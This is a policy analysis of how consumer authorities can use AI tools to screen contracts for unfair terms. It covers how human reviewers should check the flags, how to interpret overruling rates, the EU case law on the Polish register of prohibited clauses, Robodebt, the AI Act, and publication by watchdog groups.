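In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them, and the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate, because an agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard and avoid responsibility for the tool. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it, show evidence that reviewers can oversee it, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

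Some evidence supports the worry about legitimacy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People generally see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. Giving a human the final say over an algorithm's recommendation closed at least part of this gap. A reviewer can therefore make screening look fairer without making it more accurate.

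The reviewer may also take the blame when something goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cites the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

One reply to Green is that experiments may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing work close to their real jobs found a weaker effect or none. This is a fair criticism of the older research, but wrong advice still misled the caseworkers, radiologists and clinicians, who were all professionals working on familiar kinds of problem.

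In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges access to a legal assistant called JudgeGPT. Districts with more judges who had both the assistant and targeted training resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The assistant doesn't seem to have damaged the courts' work, but appeals are a crude measure of quality. The researchers also did not count how many of the assistant's errors the judges caught.

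Other researchers responding to Green accept much of the evidence and try to design better oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can work if the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control and suitable intentions. For example, a case handler who can't open the full contract lacks the relevant information, and one whose manager rewards confirmed flags may have the wrong intentions.

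In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that reviewers may be incompetent or badly motivated. He proposes adding rules and separate checks, including people who inspect decisions afterwards, so that nobody has to rely on one reviewer's good judgment.

These replies are convincing, but they also support Green's main point that an authority needs evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes. His argument doesn't justify removing the case handler, because without one, about half of the letters sent to businesses on the basis of BERT's flags would be about fair clauses.

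### What wears review down

BERT raises about 37 flags in an average contract, which would take about three hours to check at five minutes each. Case handlers who fall behind will be tempted to hurry, and paying them for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for being among the most accurate, but it made no meaningful difference. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, 37% of caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely, even though the assessment had only 45 questions.

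Well-written reasons can also mislead a lawyer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes. Their written judgments looked legally sound at first, even to the jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some cited statutes did not exist. A case handler should therefore open the cited law or earlier decision, even when the explanation sounds professional.

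The evidence is less clear on whether reviewers lose skill when software does the first reading. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports that junior lawyers' judgment is suffering, but the underlying research relied on interviews with 16 law firm leaders. A trial by University of Minnesota professors suggests otherwise. About 100 law students used a language model either from the start of their work or only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the professors, reports that those who used it early did better later, even without it. The trial is better evidence than the interviews with firm leaders, but it can't show what happens to someone who checks flags for years.

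### Remedies

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to show the case handler the exact passages a flag is based on, as Worledge and colleagues did. For a contract, the handler should also see any passages that count against the flag, such as an exception three pages later.

**Judging the clause first.** A case handler can record a verdict on a clause before seeing the tool's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, measures like this, designed to make people think for themselves, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. However, three such measures failed in an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that they can make the bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people tend to find the most effective ones frustrating.

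Hiding the tool's verdict from reviewers only works if their queue also contains clauses the tool didn't flag. These could come from the random sample that the authority reads to count the unfair clauses the tool missed.

If two readers check each flag independently and each wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms, both will confirm only 4%. But if each also wrongly dismisses 10% of correct flags, requiring both to agree would keep only 81% of them. A senior lawyer should settle disagreements, so that a correct flag isn't dropped just because one reader dismissed it.

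The second reader must not see the tool's flag or the first reader's verdict. Beck and colleagues point out that reviewers who have seen the same suggestion may agree because it influenced both, which makes their work look better than it is. To save time, the authority could use second readers only for clauses it may act on and a sample of those case handlers dismissed.

The authority can test reviewers by planting clauses with known answers in the queue, some with correct flags and some with false ones. Many of the experiments above measured automation bias this way, but they don't show that regular tests make reviewers more careful. If a case handler catches 14 of 20 planted false alarms, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so it is better to pool the results of a whole team than to rank individuals.

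Many offices would ask for a written reason only when someone overrules the tool, which makes agreeing easier. Beck and colleagues tested something similar by requiring some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. For unfair terms, such a rule would probably lead case handlers to confirm more false alarms. Requiring a one-sentence reason for every verdict would remove the imbalance in effort, though the experiment did not test that.

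### What the overruling rate shows

The share of flags that case handlers overrule is easy to track but hard to interpret. Suppose that a tool flags 100 unfair clauses and 100 fair ones, and four different reviewers check them:

| Reviewer | Flags overruled | False alarms confirmed | Unfair clauses dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50 | 50 |
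| Confirms nearly everything | 5% | 95 | 5 |
| Dismisses nearly everything | 95% | 5 | 95 |

An overruling rate of 5% is a very good sign if 95% of the flags are correct, but if many more of them are wrong, it means that the reviewer hardly checks them. A rate of 95% could mean that the tool is poor, that the reviewer distrusts it, or that the authority has deliberately set a low threshold. If the tool is well calibrated and the threshold is 5%, a careful reviewer should overrule about 95% of the flags that score just above it. Even a rate that matches the share of flags that are wrong is little evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who overruled flags at random could produce the same rate.

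In Gosciak and colleagues' study, caseworkers said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and the rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's accuracy. That rate was too low for a perfect chatbot and too high for the worst one.

The rate is still useful as a warning. If it drops from 45% to 10% in a month and the tool hasn't changed, somebody should find out why. Planted clauses can then show whether the contracts have changed or the reviewers have stopped checking.

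### A second model as checker

A second language model can read every unflagged clause at little cost, which a person who reviews only the flagged clauses can't do. This check helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Models often make the same mistakes, so adding a second screening model helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three language models recheck the mistakes that another model, Jev, made when grading medical answers. On the mistakes about which Jev had been most confident, the three gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, when independent errors would have produced about ten. Across all 92 of Jev's mistakes in that test, they repeated 56%. If a screening model missed 11% of unfair clauses and a second model repeated 56% of those misses, the pair would still miss about 6% of unfair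 clauses. That is a useful improvement, but it is about five times the 1% that both would miss if each missed 11% independently.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families was not enough when all the models used the same prompt. The authority should at least write a separate prompt for the checker and use labelled clauses to measure how often both models get the same clause wrong.

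The checker should not see the first tool's flag. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence.

A second model can also add false alarms. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for planted citation errors in legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. The systems reliably caught citations to nonexistent cases, but not citations that misrepresented real ones. A second model is therefore most useful for choosing what people read next. If the two models give different results for a clause, a lawyer should look at it, but matching results should not replace a lawyer's reading.

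### Reviewing one flagged clause

Suppose that a music streaming service has this (invented) clause in its terms: "We may change the price at any time by emailing you the new price." The tool flags it and gives the reason "Customers cannot leave when the price rises." A careful review could go as follows:

1. The software puts the clause in a queue with other flagged clauses, some unflagged ones and a few planted tests. It hides the flag and the reason, but links to a dated copy of the whole contract.
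2. The case handler reads the clause and searches the contract for anything that changes its effect. Six pages later, another clause gives customers thirty days' notice of a price rise and lets them cancel. Its last sentence says that annual plans can end only on their renewal date.
3. The case handler records a verdict with a reason. The clause is probably fair for monthly customers, who can leave. It is potentially unfair for annual customers, because the price can rise while they remain bound. The Directive's exemption for open-ended contracts doesn't help the company here, since an annual plan runs for a fixed period.
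4. The software now shows the flag and the tool's reason. The case handler sees that the reason is wrong for monthly customers and corrects it before confirming the flag.
5. A second reader receives the clause and the contract, but not the flag or the first verdict. This reader overlooks the sentence about annual plans and calls the clause fair.
6. A senior lawyer compares the two reasons with the contract, finds the sentence and agrees with the case handler.
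7. The authority stores the contract, the tool's original reason, both readers' verdicts and the senior lawyer's decision. It adds the corrected reason to the tool's database, so that the next similar flag doesn't repeat the mistake about monthly customers.

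## What must an authority be able to show before it acts on a flag?

An authority needs very little proof to examine a contract that a tool has flagged. To fine a business, it must be able to prove from the contract, the circumstances and the law that the clause is unfair, without relying on the tool's output.

No court seems to have ruled yet on a fine that began with a screening tool's flag, so the main guides are general administrative law and two EU rulings on Poland's register of prohibited clauses. Two benefits scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, also show what can go wrong when an authority automates too much.

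### What each use of a flag requires

| Use | What the authority must be able to show | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | That its figures count flags, not findings | Sampling method, tool version, error rates |
| Choice of targets | That it has power over the matter and chose on objective grounds | Scores, ranking rule, reasons for departing from it |
| Letter to a business | That a case handler read the clause in context and had a legal concern | Dated contract, case handler's reasons, the letter and reply |
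| Evidence in a case | That the clause is unfair and the business had a fair hearing | All of the above, plus the full history of the flag |
| Automatic sanction | That a law allows a penalty without an individual assessment | Probably no record would be enough |

An authority that publishes a market survey without naming businesses mainly has to describe its figures correctly, because nobody's rights depend on the survey. If it reports how many contracts contain a flag, it should also report the share of flags that lawyers confirmed in a random sample. Otherwise, many readers would mistake the flags for findings of unfairness.

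Authorities usually have wide discretion over which businesses to examine, and a business can't normally escape a fine by pointing out that its competitors use the same clause. But a screening tool can make that choice unfair without anyone intending it. If the tool raised more false alarms in contracts translated from another language, foreign sellers would face more investigations than local ones. The authority could detect this by comparing how often case handlers confirm flags for foreign and local sellers.

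Informal letters, such as UOKiK's soft calls, are not decisions, so businesses cannot appeal against them. This makes the letters quick, but it also means that courts are unlikely to correct mistaken ones. Each letter should therefore quote the clause, give the date of the contract, explain the legal concern and state that the authority has not found the clause unfair. A small shop owner can check a concern such as "this clause lets you keep the deposit even if you cancel the order yourself", but learns nothing useful from "our software identified this clause".

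In a formal case, the business has a right to know the objections and answer them before the authority decides. This right is a general principle of EU law and binds national authorities when they apply EU rules. Under Polish competition law, too, UOKiK's president can base a final decision only on objections the business was able to answer. The business can normally inspect the file, the authority must give reasons for its decision, and a court must be able to review it.

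A score of 0.95 doesn't satisfy any of these requirements. The business can't respond to a number alone, and a court can't tell from it whether the test of good faith was applied correctly. Likewise, a business can't defend its clause by showing that the tool gave it a low score or didn't flag it.

Automatic sanctions for unfair terms would be very hard to justify. The law leaves the decision to an official or a court, the test for unfairness depends on circumstances outside the text, and the size of a fine usually depends on factors such as how long the business used the clause. Sole traders have extra protection under the GDPR, which generally prohibits decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing of personal data. Adding an official who approves everything may not avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held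 that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

Automation is best suited to checking whether a business has removed a clause that a final decision prohibits. Even this check can go wrong, for instance if the software finds the old clause on a page that tells customers it no longer applies. A person could notice that in a minute, so an authority would gain little by skipping human review.

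### A file that a court can check

Suppose the consumer authority fines the (invented) music streaming service that could raise the price of annual plans while customers remained bound. On appeal, the company denies that its terms contained the sentence about annual plans on the date in question, points out that the tool's original reason was wrong for monthly customers, and claims that the case handler merely approved the software's output.

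The authority can answer the first argument with a copy of the whole contract that records the web address, the time, the language and the country the page was meant for. It should also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anybody alters the text. If an outside service timestamps the hash, the company can't easily suggest that the authority edited the copy later. But none of this proves which terms a customer accepted when signing up. The authority may need the company's own records to show that.

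The second argument is harmless if the authority kept the tool's reason, the case handler's correction and the time of each. A court can then see that the decision rests on the corrected reason. If the authority kept only the final version, the company might suspect that someone edited the file afterwards.

For the third argument, the authority needs evidence of the case handler's own thinking. An entry that reads "confirmed, 14:32" doesn't show that anyone read the contract. The record is much more convincing if the case handler entered a verdict before seeing the flag and gave a reason that cites the sentence about annual plans.

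The file should also record the tool's version and the threshold in use when it flagged the clause. If the tool is a language model, the file should include the full prompt, the exact model version and the settings. If the tool matches clauses with earlier findings, the file should include the stored example and the state of the database on that day. The authority should also keep the output, because it may not be able to reproduce the result later, especially if a commercial provider withdraws the model before the appeal.

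These records take up little space. If each clause needed 10 kilobytes, a programme of 200,000 clauses would need about 2 gigabytes. If the authority also kept the records of unflagged clauses, it could later investigate why the tool missed an unfair one.

It is less clear how much of this the business may see. Authorities can often withhold internal working notes, and disclosing the full list of stored examples would help drafters avoid flags. But a business can't contest reasoning it doesn't know about. In a 2017 case about nitrogen permits, the Dutch Council of State required authorities that base decisions partly on software to publish its assumptions and data on their own initiative, so that people could challenge them.

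A sensible rule would be for the authority to disclose everything its decision relies on and keep the rest for the court. If the decision relies only on the contract and the law, the score has no bearing on whether the clause is unfair. If it relies on the clause being equivalent to a registered one, the business needs to see the registered clause and the earlier judgment.

### What a match with a registered clause proves

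ARBUZ looks for passages that resemble terms already known to be unfair, so an authority needs to know how much such a match proves. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has considered this in two cases, both from Poland.

The first, C-119/15, involved the travel agency Biuro Partner. UOKiK had fined it for using terms equivalent to entries in the register, although the agency had taken no part in the cases behind those entries. The Court's Advocate General considered that this system was incompatible with the Directive and excessively restricted the agency's right to be heard.

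The CJEU (2016) nevertheless accepted the system on two conditions. The business must be able to dispute effectively in court whether the terms are materially identical, given all the relevant circumstances and especially the harm to consumers. It must also be able to challenge the amount of any fine. The Court based these conditions on the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a right that protects businesses as well as consumers.

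A similarity score can't establish that two terms are materially identical in this sense. Suppose a tool matches a gym's ban on refunds with a registered ban from another gym's contract. If the first gym charges by the week and lets members leave at any time, the ban costs them a few euros. If the second gym's members paid upfront for two years, the same words could cost them hundreds of euros.

The ruling also covered only terms that a court had prohibited in a final judgment. Flags that officials confirmed and added to ARBUZ's database do not have that status. A match with one of them can help a case handler spot a problem, but in a formal case the authority would have to prove unfairness from the beginning. The tool should therefore show whether each stored example comes from a final judgment, an administrative decision or an official's opinion.

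The second case, *Case C-139/22, mBank (Polish register of unlawful terms)* (2023), concerned a mortgage loan. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not prevent national authorities from treating a term as unfair "merely by virtue of the fact" that it is equivalent to a registered one. This seems to make a match decisive, and the law firm interpreted the ruling that way in its note published by Chambers.

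The ruling allows member states to let an authority act on a match with a register entry alone, but doesn't require them to. The Directive sets a minimum level of protection, which Article 8 lets member states exceed. An authority can therefore rely on a match alone only if national law gives register entries that effect.

According to a commentary on the judgment, *Alternative terms on performance, average consumers... tune in to CJEU in mBank* (2023), the register must also be transparent and up to date. The national court must warn the parties that it intends to rely on an entry, and the business must have a chance to argue that the entry doesn't apply to its contract.

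The match in the mBank case was also unusually close. According to the full text of the judgment, the CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour (neuvième chambre)* (2023), two borrowers took out a loan of 246,500 zloty, indexed to the Swiss franc, in 2009. The register entries, from 2014 and 2021, came from standard contracts that mBank itself used, and the Polish court had already found that the loan clauses had the same content. A match between an energy supplier's clause and an old entry about a gym would be much weaker evidence.

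In *An important judgment of the CJEU on the register of abusive clauses* (2023), UOKiK welcomed the ruling because it could speed up court cases. The ruling may help less now, because a business could argue that a register limited to pre-2016 cases is out of date. An authority would be safer using an old entry as a starting point and proving unfairness separately.

### When another clause doesn't help

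The mBank ruling also affects how a case handler should read the rest of a contract. One clause made the borrowers repay in zloty at an exchange rate the bank set freely. Another let them repay in francs, which they could buy anywhere. The bank argued that this choice made the first clause harmless.

The Court disagreed. An unfair term stays unfair even if another term offers a fair alternative, because the business may be counting on consumers not to notice or understand the alternative.

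An exception that applies automatically is different from one that customers must invoke. The Dropbox clause on San Francisco courts did not bind people whose local law allowed them to sue at home, and they did not have to do anything to be exempt. So if a case handler dismisses a flag because of another clause, the file should record whether that clause protects every affected customer or only those who find it and act on it.

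### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income benefit claimants had reported with tax records. It often spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so had A$13,000 of undeclared income during the half-year on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

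Australia's Federal Court said in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the averaging method might not comply with the law.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair was less automated. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checking, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the highest-scoring applications had no information on why the scores were high. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit after even a small mistake, and many fell deeply into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

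Robodebt treated a calculation as proof of a debt, whereas the Dutch model mainly chose whom to check. Much of the Dutch harm came afterwards, from officials' actions and the law. An authority that uses a tool only to choose which businesses to check should therefore also consider how harshly it treats them.

Both cases also show that a right to go to court is not enough. In Australia, a tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging in individual cases, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court settled the matter until 2019. Dutch courts upheld the full repayments for years before the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. An authority should record the flags and cases it has lost or dropped and look for patterns, because each may otherwise seem like an isolated mistake.

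The comparison with contract screening has limits. Both sides can read a contract, so a wrong flag is usually much easier to disprove than a debt based on old wages. Businesses generally have more money and better access to lawyers than people on benefits. UOKiK also has to prove that a clause is unfair, while Robodebt made claimants prove they owed nothing.

A letter that vaguely asks a small business to justify a clause can in practice shift the burden of proof onto the business. The authority can reduce this risk by first explaining why it thinks the clause may be unfair.

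### Is a screening tool "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. A tool that screens contracts for a consumer authority is probably not high-risk, although two entries in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, come close to covering it.

The first is law enforcement, which the Act defines as work by or for authorities that prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or carry out criminal penalties. UOKiK's cases on unfair terms are administrative, so they fall outside this definition even though the fines can be very large. The Act's recitals treat the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities the same way. If a country made the use of certain terms a crime, the authority would still have to check whether its tool matches one of the uses listed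 in the entry. These include assessing the reliability of evidence and the risk that a person will offend, neither of which is much like flagging a clause.

The second entry covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. ARBUZ comes close to this description, but UOKiK is an administrative body rather than a judicial one. If the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection used the same software to help it decide an appeal, the entry would probably apply. The entry also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so a court might argue that a simple search of the register qualifies.

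If a Polish court still decided these cases in the first instance, as it did before the 2016 reform, a tool that helped it judge clauses could be high-risk. The same tool doing much the same work at UOKiK probably isn't, even though the business has as much to lose.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest. A court that buys such a tool should still plan for the duties, since it will probably use the tool for several years.

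A consumer authority could follow the same rules voluntarily, but some would need strengthening. For example, the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. An appeal over an unfair term can take years, so the authority should keep its logs until nobody can challenge the decision.

### Will the European Commission be able to fine businesses over unfair terms?

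On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act and a new Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation. The Commission currently coordinates national authorities in cross-border consumer cases but can't enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Under the proposals, it could investigate large-scale cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

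The Commission's fines could be much larger than national ones. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), national law would still have to allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned when authorities act together. If a company earned €10 billion worldwide, including €4 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while each country's maximum would have to be at least €160 million.

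These powers probably won't cover unfair terms as such. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points to a recital in the proposal under which the Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly, without national legislation. The Digital Fairness Act would turn the directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission calls this change a "legal precondition" for central enforcement. Directive 93/13 on unfair terms would remain a directive, which each member state applies through its own law.

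The Commission had already signalled this approach. *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported an official's explanation that direct applicability would give the Commission direct powers in the biggest cross-border cases, but it quoted no plans for unfair terms.

The Commission could still act against some clauses, because the proposal also covers fairness in contracts, though only where the conduct counts as a commercial practice. A subscription clause that makes customers cancel by telephone might be unfair under national law and also breach the proposed rules on easy cancellation. A clause that wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund might be a misleading practice. The Commission would then have to prove a breach of those rules, which a tool trained to find unfair terms was not trained to detect.

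National authorities would therefore keep most of the work on unfair terms. They can already cooperate on it under the EU's current Consumer Protection Cooperation rules, *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017). Shared screening could help them find the same clause in several countries, but each authority would still need a case file that meets its own procedural rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, expect a regulation to reduce differences in interpretation between countries. If they are right, software that screens for unfair commercial practices may become easier to share, but tools for unfair terms will still have to handle 27 national versions of the law.

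None of this is law yet. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) notes that the proposals now go to the European Parliament and the Council, which may change them. The Digital Fairness Act would start to apply twelve months after entering into force.

### Public registers of algorithms

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish registers that describe algorithms that public bodies use. An entry typically explains what a system is for, what data it uses and how people oversee it. ARBUZ's precision and recall are not public, so an entry with those two figures, the test method and the date would be an improvement.

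The entry can state the kinds of clause the authority screens for and how often the tool is wrong. It can leave out the stored examples and the exact threshold so that it doesn't reveal how to avoid a flag.

Outsiders may also be able to demand information. In 2021 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that the algorithm for assigning judges to cases was public information. A request for a description of ARBUZ might succeed on similar grounds, though UOKiK could argue that disclosure would help businesses evade checks.

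### Buying a tool without losing control of it

An authority's access to many records depends on its contract with the supplier. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the authority may not know which version flagged a clause. If the supplier treats the prompt or the training data as a trade secret, the authority may be unable to answer a judge's question about them.

Before it buys a tool, an authority should therefore secure the right to notice of updates, logs it can read without the supplier, permission to show technical details to a court, and a copy of its data when the contract ends. It also needs the right to publish test results, because the supplier could otherwise block the figures that would show whether the tool works.

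Poland avoided some of these problems by choosing a state research institute to build ARBUZ. But an authority may still need permission to reuse outside software in a tool, even when the taxpayer has paid for the rest. An authority has the least control over a commercial language model, so it should at least be able to export its prompts and test cases and run them on a competitor's model.

UOKiK is preparing guidelines on using AI in its own work. It presents them as part of its EU-funded project on dark patterns, which began in 2023, so it isn't clear whether they will apply to ARBUZ. UOKiK's president, Tomasz Chróstny, said that AI will not take over the office's role as guardian of consumer rights. The guidelines could make that promise easy to verify by requiring officials to write their own reasons for every letter and decision that began with a flag, and by forbidding them to cite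 a score as proof that a clause is unfair.

### Watchdog groups

A consumer association or volunteer project cannot fine anyone, so it doesn't owe businesses a hearing, access to its files or a formal decision. It can publish criticism much faster than an authority. But if it accuses a business falsely, the business may sue.

In Poland, a company can sue over damage to its good name, and the publisher must then show that it acted lawfully. In England, a company that trades for profit must prove that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss. The publisher can defend the statement as honest opinion if the statement indicates what the opinion is based on.

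Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1975, when it protected critical product tests as long as the testers were neutral and competent and made a genuine effort to be accurate. By analogy, a group that publishes a contract review would be in a much better position if a lawyer had read each flagged clause. A group that published all its flags knowing half were wrong would find it hard to claim that it had tried to be accurate.

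If the group writes "This company uses three illegal clauses", it may have to prove that. Writing "We consider this clause potentially unfair because it allows price rises without notice" gives an opinion and its basis, which readers can compare with the quoted clause. A general disclaimer that the software may make mistakes is less useful, since readers still don't know which flags to distrust.

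If a language model writes the explanations, the AI Act may require a label saying so. The Act generally requires disclosure when someone professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A label doesn't protect the group from a claim that the text is false.

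Fear of lawsuits can also silence accurate criticism, because even a weak claim costs money to defend. A 2024 EU directive on abusive lawsuits against public participation, often called SLAPPs, requires member states to let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early. It covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a local group in a dispute with a local company may have to rely on national law.

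Before publishing, a watchdog group can send the business the quoted clause, the date of the contract and the group's objection, and allow a week or two for a reply. The business may point out an exception that the group missed, or change the clause. If the group later passes the matter to an authority, it should send the same material and the business's reply. The authority would still have to read the contract itself, because neither the flag nor the group's opinion is a finding of unfairness.
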